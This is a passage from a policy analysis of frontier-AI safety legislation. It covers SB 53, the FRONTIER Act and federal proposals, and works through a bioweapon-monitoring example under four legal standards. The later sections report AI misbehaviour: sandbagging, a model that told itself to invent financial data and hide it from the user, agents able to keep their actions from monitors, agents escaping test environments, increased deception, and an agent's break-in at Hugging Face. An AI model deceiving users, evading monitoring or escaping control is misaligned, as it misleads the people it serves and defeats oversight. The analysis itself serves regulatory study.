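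The value of a verifier's attestation depends on the criteria the verifier uses. If the verifier checks a developer against the developer's own framework, the attestation is similar to an Illinois audit. If the verifier applies its own safety criteria, it sets a level of safety that the developer did not choose, and the attestation may provide some information about the model. Legislators would then have given a private body much of the judgement that Congress gave to the NRC, and the quality of the standard would depend on how closely the state supervised that body. Competing verifiers might also attract customers by being lenient.

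AB 1405, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given people a way to report misconduct. A register can help keep dishonest auditors out of the market, but it does not determine what an auditor has to attest. That depends on the law or contract that requires the audit, and SB 53 as enacted does not require one.

### Why legislators chose disclosure

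Newsom found that SB 1047 lacked evidence and convened a group to supply it, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group's report, released in June 2025, emphasized transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 was an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

The main argument for disclosure starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Safeguards imposed early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if legislators wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave no time to act. Compared with imposing safeguards, requiring disclosure places little burden on companies if the fears about AI are exaggerated, and it produces some of the missing evidence if they are not.

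Companies also know more about their models than anyone else. The working group compared this with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. Some AI companies were already publishing useful information voluntarily. In 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When a company discloses such a threshold, outside experts can check its claim by testing the model against the threshold. But the Legislature found that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public, which is a good reason to require disclosure.

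The working group also hoped that disclosure and outside verification would start a "race to the top", because a company with weak practices would attract scrutiny. This is plausible but unproven, and a cautious company might instead learn from its rivals' frameworks that it could do less without attracting scrutiny.

Politics also shaped SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They reduced the maximum fine, required assessments of in-house risks to be summarized confidentially for the state rather than disclosed publicly, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The last two changes are hard to justify by the need for evidence, because they reduce how much of it the public sees. Newsom nevertheless presented the law as a blueprint for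 other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### A level that the developer sets

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported SB 53 but sharply criticized self-assessment. In July 2025 it wrote that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. It proposed annual independent audits starting in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer included the audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicted that safety advocates would keep pressing for them, and Illinois has since adopted them.

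The objection to compulsory audits was that the field was not ready. People who commented on the working group's draft cited a lack of evaluation standards, weak measurement science and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. The same problems would have affected a legal limit on risk, since a regulator cannot enforce a limit that nobody can measure. These problems are a serious argument for starting with disclosure, but they do not show that the companies' own limits are acceptable.

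Audits answer only part of the committee's criticism. In Illinois, an outside auditor checks whether a developer follows its safety protocol, but the developer still writes the protocol. The audits that California's committee proposed would have gone slightly further, because the auditor would also have judged whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices. That would have discouraged vague protocols, but a developer could still have written a clear one that allowed a great deal of risk.

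Outside standards could eventually narrow a company's choice of risk thresholds. California and Illinois require each company's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a standards body published a widely accepted threshold for help with biological weapons, a company that ignored it would have to do so publicly. But neither statute requires companies to adopt such a threshold, and developers still have a large say in thresholds set by industry consensus.

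SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill both leave negligence law in place by providing that their duties add to those under other laws. A developer that fully complied with a weak framework could therefore still be liable for failing to take reasonable care, but only after someone had been hurt. The injured person's lawyers could then use the company's published thresholds as evidence, compare them with those of its competitors and ask a jury whether a careful developer would have released the model.

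## Federal bills on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois let each developer set its own limit on risk. Several federal proposals would give at least part of that decision to an official, a judge or a licensed private inspector. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December 2026. The two most important texts, a Senate bill of 2024 and the FRONTIER Act of 2026, do not contain the phrases "adequate protection" or "reasonable assurance" and use other words to describe how safe a model must be.

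### A federal office that could block a release

Senator Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced S. 5616 on 19 December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and the office could test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A review would have gone like this:

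1. The office designs a standard evaluation and a rubric for judging the results. It also sets a "baseline risk", which measures what a person could do without such a model.
2. The developer runs the evaluation and sends in the results, with written notice that it wants to deploy the model.
3. The head of the office, an Under Secretary, may open a review and then has 90 days to finish it.
4. The Under Secretary determines whether the developer has "sufficiently mitigated" against outputs that pose the listed risks.
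5. If the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit its deployment.
6. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each can take another 90 days.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

"Sufficiently" functions here much as "adequate" does in the Atomic Energy Act. It sets no numerical threshold, and the office would have defined it through its rubrics. The test did not mention the cost of precautions or the benefits of the model. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit relied partly on a similar omission when it barred the NRC from considering cost, but it also relied on decades of agency practice. To argue that costs and benefits should count, a developer could have pointed to the bill's opening statement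 that the government should help American companies keep their lead over foreign rivals.

The office was less like a licensing body than its name suggests. A reactor cannot operate until the NRC finds it safe enough. Under S. 5616, a review was optional, and the Under Secretary could stop a model only by finding against it. The bill did not expressly require developers to wait during a review, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. A staff shortage at the NRC delays reactors, whereas one at this office would have let models go out unreviewed.

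The bill also required a covered model to be "accessible to users in the United States", which would exclude any unreleased model. This was probably a drafting mistake, since a literal reading would have nullified the whole review procedure.

S. 5616 lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market.

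### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors' copy of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers by how much they and their affiliates together earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

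| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Also publish and follow a risk framework, register, and have a yearly audit of compliance |
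| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough |

A company has to meet both financial conditions to move up a tier. A laboratory that had raised and spent $30 billion but sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a framework or satisfy a verifier, however capable its model was.

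As with a licence, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has registered, which requires a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receives it but has no power to reject it on the ground that a model is dangerous.

### The verifier's test and adequate protection

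The verifiers are private "independent verification organizations" that the Under Secretary would license. Each very large developer would hire one to assess its framework, governance, monitoring and response to risks it has found. The verifier would have to decide whether these achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" will "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking account of the probability and size of both.

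The verifier's test and the Atomic Energy Act both use the word "adequate", but the two tests are very different. Suppose two models each carry a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The first model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and the second brings $500 million. The first passes the verifier's test and the second fails, although both pose the same danger to the public. Nuclear law would treat them alike, because the need for a plant has no bearing on whether it is safe enough.

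The verifier's test can also be more lenient than negligence law, because it compares a model's total benefits with its total risks rather than assessing each precaution. Suppose a $10 million filter would halve the risk from the first model, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. A reasonably careful developer would install it. The verifier's test, read literally, doesn't require the filter, because the model's benefits already exceed its risks without it.

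The most similar older standard is the Food and Drug Administration's test for medical devices, which also weighs benefits against risks. A patient who receives a replacement heart valve gets the benefit and bears most of the risk. With an AI model, the benefits may go largely to the company and its customers while strangers bear the risk of an engineered disease. The bill does not say whose benefits count or how an organisation hired for its knowledge of AI safety should estimate them.

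The definition's only indication of the required level of confidence is the word "ensure". Taken literally, that means certainty, which no verifier could provide, and the bill has no equivalent of SB 1047's statement that reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. In practice, the verifiers' professional judgement and the Under Secretary's regulations would set the required level.

Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, and the Under Secretary must find every element of its plan adequate. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved fail the test, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a real reason not to please the companies that pay them. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes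 unless an injured person proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, which removes another reason to be careful.

### What follows an unfavourable report

A verifier must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it finds a weakness, it recommends corrective actions. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier then has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy.

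No clause expressly requires the developer to carry out the recommendations or hold back the model. The penalties, up to $1 million a day, are for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, or not sending and publishing the required documents. A developer could therefore receive a failing report, state that it disagrees, publish the required documents on time and release its next model without breaking these provisions.

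The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap. The bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing verifiers, so it is unclear whether it applies to developers. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for frameworks, including how they deal with risk thresholds. A bold official could use that power to set numerical limits, as the AEC did for emergency cooling. The sponsors probably don't expect this, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

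Even so, the assessment goes further than the Illinois audit, because the verifier would also judge whether the framework was any good.

The Foundation for American Innovation defends private verifiers on the ground that technical experts should make technical decisions. It expects the work to attract former engineers from AI companies, people from the insurance industry and staff of government safety institutes, and thinks the arrangement will adapt well as AI changes. These expectations are plausible, but nobody has yet licensed a verifier under such a law. The sponsors seem to have had doubts too, because the bill requires a yearly report to Congress on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry.

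### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model, and only if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If a model fails its test and the verifier finds such a risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March.

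- The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too pressing.
- It has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, or earlier if a hearing ends sooner. Before it lapses, the Secretary can issue a final order with written findings.
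- A final order issued on 15 April lasts until 14 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

Courts can review a provisional order before a final order is issued only on constitutional grounds. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

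The threshold for an order may be lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53. On a literal reading, a present risk is enough, even if the harm is years away. For example, a model that could help someone make a virus two years from now poses that risk today. Developers would argue that "imminent" must require more than this, and under *Loper Bright* a court would use its own judgment to interpret the term.

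The model's benefits play no part in this test. A very useful model could therefore satisfy its verifier and still receive an emergency order.

The FRONTIER Act contains something close to the power of suspension that Judge Bazelon wanted in the Maine Yankee case, but it does not require a licence, so the burden is on the government to prove danger rather than on the developer to prove safety. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

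### The effect on state laws

Congress preempts state law when it displaces it with a federal rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that proposed three years of preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI thought a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it preempted fewer state laws and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

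The July bill's preemption has no time limit but covers only three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could not enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. Generally applicable laws would still apply, and these should include the negligence law under which an injured person could sue.

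A state rule forbidding the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, like the one New York repealed, is not obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Read literally, the clause would therefore displace the mild state laws and leave states free to pass the strict kind that governors had rejected. A court might well read the clause more broadly, and it plainly covers a state requirement to obtain approval or certification before release.

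The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the aim is to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, makes the same case. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. The bill count is also a poor measure of the problem the FRONTIER Act addresses, because the three laws its sponsors name are fairly similar.

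On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the federal rules into a floor, overriding only state laws that are weaker. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

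A federal floor would preserve the state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. This could be hard to judge if, for example, a state required audits twice as often as Congress does but allowed less independent auditors.

### Two drafts with a power to block

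Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it, relying on a Reuters report based on aides and other people close to the talks. Companies would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

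The draft combined a duty taken from negligence law with a decision before release. SB 1047 similarly paired reasonable care with a ban on release, but it left the first judgement to the company. The word "unsafe" would need a definition. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September, so it is impossible to know how strict the Senate test was or whether it took cost into account. They were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Republicans will lose both the majority leadership and the committee chair in January 2027.

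Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill that autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

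Anthropic's draft uses the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for harm but requires the government to persuade a judge before it can act. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official acts first and a court later reviews whether the decision was reasonable. Requiring a judge's approval first protects a company from a hasty or politically motivated order, but it delays action, and the government would have to explain a novel technical danger to a judge who is unlikely to be an expert in it. The draft was still private in early November, and nobody had introduced it.

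Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally, and independent tests that would let the government block unsafe models. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Thresholds set by someone other than the developer would be closer to the nuclear approach than anything in Anthropic's earlier draft. But this was a blog post outlining principles for a law, and it did not define the thresholds.

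### House proposals in late 2026

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

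Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The bill might not have applied to that breach, because it covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach involved an unreleased model and began inside an OpenAI test.

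Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October, was the proposal closest to reactor licensing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need a federal charter to operate, and Congress itself would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in government testing facilities and obtain federal approval before release. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as the applicant does under nuclear law. Jayapal had not introduced a bill, and her framework did not define "AI company".

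Three other House members published an outline for a bipartisan AI safety bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The table sets out the proposals that would have someone other than the developer judge a model.

| Proposal | Test | Who decides, and when | Do cost or benefits count? | Result of an adverse decision |
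|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | "Insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security | An Under Secretary, who may choose to review before release | The test mentions neither | Ban on release |
| FRONTIER Act, verifiers | Benefits "outweigh" catastrophic risk | A licensed private body, at least every six months | Benefits do | Recommendations and a published report |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce, at any time | The test mentions neither | Suspension or restriction |
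| Senate draft | Unsafe, with no published definition | The government, before release | Unknown | Ban on release, open to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, near-term risk of grave harm | A federal judge, when the Department of Commerce asks | Neither, in Baker Botts' summary | Court order halting the model |
| Charter framework | Demonstrated safety, with no published definition | The federal government, before release | Unknown | No release |

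Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for blocking a vote, so four Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this is probably achievable. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

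### Approval before release

The case for requiring approval is that some harms cannot be undone. A court cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if it can order compensation after a cyberattack. Requiring approval also puts the burden of ambiguous test results on the developer, which has to wait, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it go ahead.

Delay is the most obvious drawback. A developer that lost its first review under S. 5616, then a second review and then an appeal could have waited 270 days. That wait might be worth it to avoid a pandemic, but the same rule would delay harmless models and useful ones, including an updated model that fixed a safety problem in the old one. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom hears about a benefit they postponed. Reformers make that complaint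 about the NRC.

An agency might also lack the staff and methods to do the work. S. 5616 would have authorised $50 million for its office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for experts. The office would have had a year to produce a standard evaluation. The NRC, by contrast, has had half a century to develop its methods, and its engineers review machines whose parts they can inspect. Private verifiers might ease the shortage of staff, but they would also lack settled methods.

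Approval can also protect established companies, because a large company can more easily afford lawyers, testers and months without revenue. S. 5616 would have applied to developers of any size above the computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act's tiers address this by exempting small companies from most of the scrutiny. The exemption makes sense only if smaller companies' models are less dangerous, which the bill assumes. Large companies have objections too. NetChoice, an industry group, said the June draft's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

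The Hugging Face breach points to a problem with tying approval to release. Unlike a reactor that has not been fueled, a trained AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. S. 5616 defined deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so its office could not have blocked internal use. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could block it, and Amodei's outline would require an assessment before training began. Moving the decision earlier would cover more of the danger, but officials would have to judge a model that nobody had yet been able to test.

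## One release decision under four standards

A developer has trained a large AI model that can help with some of the steps in making a biological weapon. The developer wants to sell access to the model and could first install a monitoring system that reads requests and blocks dangerous ones. Even if everyone agrees on the facts, whether the law requires the system depends on the standard. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

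| Assumed figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the monitoring | $3 million |
| Yearly chance of a critical harm without it | 1 in 2,000 |
| Yearly chance with it | 1 in 20,000 |
| Property damage if the harm happens | $500 million |
| Deaths, in the worse version | 1,000 |
| Value of preventing one death | $13 million |
| Highest yearly chance allowed, if the law sets a limit | 1 in 10,000 |

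### Reasonable care

The Hand formula from negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. The monitoring lowers the yearly chance of harm from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000, a reduction of 0.00045.

| | Property damage only | Property damage and 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $500 million | $13.5 billion |
| Expected loss prevented each year | $225,000 | $6.1 million |
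| Yearly cost of the monitoring | $3 million | $3 million |
| Does the formula require it? | No | Yes |

The answer changes at a loss of about $6.7 billion, which is the property damage plus roughly 475 deaths. If one expert expected an attack to kill 300 people and another expected 700, they would therefore disagree about what the law requires, even if they agreed on everything else.

The answer also changes with the cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of monitoring its own training and evaluation at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, $3 million would pay for monitoring only $15 million of computing. A developer with $500 million of computing to monitor would pay $100 million a year, and the formula would not require the monitoring even with 1,000 deaths at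 stake. More customers would probably attract more attackers and raise the expected loss, but not necessarily in proportion.

### A limit that ignores cost

Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 that ignores cost, as adequate protection does in nuclear law, the unmonitored model's risk is five times too high. Whether the monitoring costs $3 million or $300 million, the developer must install it, find another measure that brings the chance below the limit, or keep the model off the market.

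This standard can require more than reasonable care even when lives are at stake. Suppose a simple filter costs $500,000 a year and cuts the chance of harm to 1 in 8,000. Replacing it with the full monitoring would cost another $2.5 million and prevent only another $1 million of expected loss, so the Hand formula requires only the filter. The limit requires the full monitoring because a 1 in 8,000 chance of harm still exceeds it.

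The limit can also require less than reasonable care. Once the monitoring is running, a further check that costs $100,000 and halves the remaining chance of harm would prevent about $340,000 of expected loss a year. A careful developer would add it, but the limit wouldn't require it. In nuclear law, such improvements fall in the upper tier, where the NRC may weigh cost.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects numerical limits used in other industries. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Those figures apply to the risk to one person, while the limit in the example applies to an event that could kill a thousand. For events of that size, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses an illustrative limit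 of 1 in 10 million a year. The monitored model's risk would be 500 times that limit.

### Reasonable assurance

The developer had to estimate the 1 in 20,000 figure, which the example has so far treated as known. Suppose its staff assumed that someone makes a serious attempt to use the model for a mass attack about once every ten years, that one attempt in 20 gets past the monitoring, and that one in 100 of those leads to a successful attack. Multiplying these gives 1 in 20,000 a year. Without the monitoring, half of the attempts would get past the model's ordinary refusals, which gives 1 in 2,000 a year.

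Now suppose the developer is unsure how good the monitoring is.

| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get past the monitoring | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Yearly chance of a critical harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Within the limit of 1 in 10,000? | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the Hand formula, the uncertainty makes no difference because, with 1,000 deaths at stake, the monitoring is worth its cost at either end of the range. Reasonable assurance requires the developer to install the monitoring and also to have good grounds for thinking that the pessimistic column is wrong.

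The developer could hire outside teams to play the attacker. The limit corresponds to 1 attempt in 10 succeeding. If 30 teams tried and all failed, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10 such attempts would succeed. If one team succeeded, the developer would need 46 teams in all, with no other successes, to be equally confident.

Each trial would have to be a whole campaign by a determined attacker, not a single request. If one request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 different ones succeeds almost 10% of the time. A developer that counted single requests could report a 0.1% failure rate for a system barely within the limit.

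These trials would test only one of the three figures. Experiments in which novices attempt harmless versions of the laboratory work might help with the third figure. No experiment can measure how often people will try to misuse the model, and if they try once a year instead of once in ten years, the chance of harm with monitoring goes back up to 1 in 2,000.

The developer could also add safety margin instead of gathering more evidence. Suppose a second check stops three-quarters of the attempts that get past the first. The range becomes 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 400,000, which is within the limit even at the pessimistic end. Similarly, the NRC lets reviewers ask for less detail about a design that is far inside a limit. But the calculation assumes the second check still works when the first has failed, and a trick that gets past one AI monitor may well get past another.

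No AI statute or bill specifies 95%, or any other degree of confidence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Hardly anyone in this debate disagrees, but his point does not settle whether 30 teams are enough.

### A published plan

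A law like SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, so whether the developer must install the monitoring depends on what it wrote. If its plan allows release at any yearly chance below 1 in 1,000, it can release the model without monitoring. If its plan sets the limit at 1 in 10,000, it must install the monitoring regardless of cost. If the developer also commits to 95% confidence in the plan, it has imposed a form of reasonable assurance on itself.

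Real plans seldom use such numbers. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies set thresholds for what a model can do but did not seem to set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this pattern. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, describes conditions for halting work when safeguards are "insufficient to manage the risks".

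With a plan like that, the developer in the example would have to decide for itself whether 1 in 2,000 is small enough. An attorney general who disagreed would have trouble proving that the developer broke its promise. The developer can also change the plan between models. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and the separate plan it published to comply with SB 53 says that plan will change too.

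### What reactor engineers can measure

Of the four standards, only reasonable assurance depends directly on the quality of the evidence, so it matters whether anyone can supply good enough evidence about a frontier model. For comparison, the safety record of nuclear reactors alone could not show that the yearly risk of an accident is below 1 in 10,000, because that would take about 30,000 years of reactor operation without such an accident. The 94 American power reactors would need more than 300 years to accumulate that much operation.

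Engineers get around this by dividing a plant into parts. Codes based on long experience with similar parts specify the materials, thickness and inspection methods for pressure vessels and pipes. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. If a type of pump has started 300 times in a row, an engineer can be about 95% confident that it fails to start in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. If two such pumps fail independently, both would fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts. Operating history then shows what the calculation left out.

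A reactor risk analysis sometimes leaves out a great deal. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled backup equipment that was not supposed to fail all at once, and at the Fermi reactor, loose metal plates blocked the flow of coolant, which nobody had foreseen. Reactor risk estimates are uncertain too, but many of their inputs come from counting real events.

### What AI tests can show

The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it can't do the dangerous thing. Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safety cases for the models of the time could rest on this argument, with capability tests as evidence. The argument gets harder to make as models improve. In August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of its two thresholds. A developer whose model can do the dangerous thing has to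 rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

Capability tests can also mislead because a model, unlike a pump, may perform differently when it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI said it was still developing evaluations for risks including sandbagging, or intentional underperformance. Its September 2026 guidelines for training recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

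A test may also be too short. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model in 2026 after incidents during long tasks. It concluded that evaluations are most useful when their tasks resemble real ones in kind and length. It turned the observed failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them made the model safer in real use. Reactor regulators learn from failures in much the same way, but this method works only after failures have occurred.

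Nobody outside the companies has good failure rates for AI either. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. The reports did not show how often such things happened across its models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of times the models were used as well as the number of failures.

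Tests of safeguards have been more informative, mostly because they found flaws. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The article also reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments during its autumn pause. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training on 1 October.

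Such a result is ambiguous evidence of safety. Fixing the flaws makes the system safer, but finding them shows that it was less safe than its builders thought. A trend would be better evidence. If equal rounds of testing found 12 flaws, then five, then none, a developer could reasonably argue that few were left. But each new model may be better at finding flaws than the one used in the last round.

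A year of good behaviour by one version of an AI model is weak evidence about the next, whereas much of a reactor's operating record can apply to a second reactor of the same design. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend) and showed more deception, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

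### Safety cases

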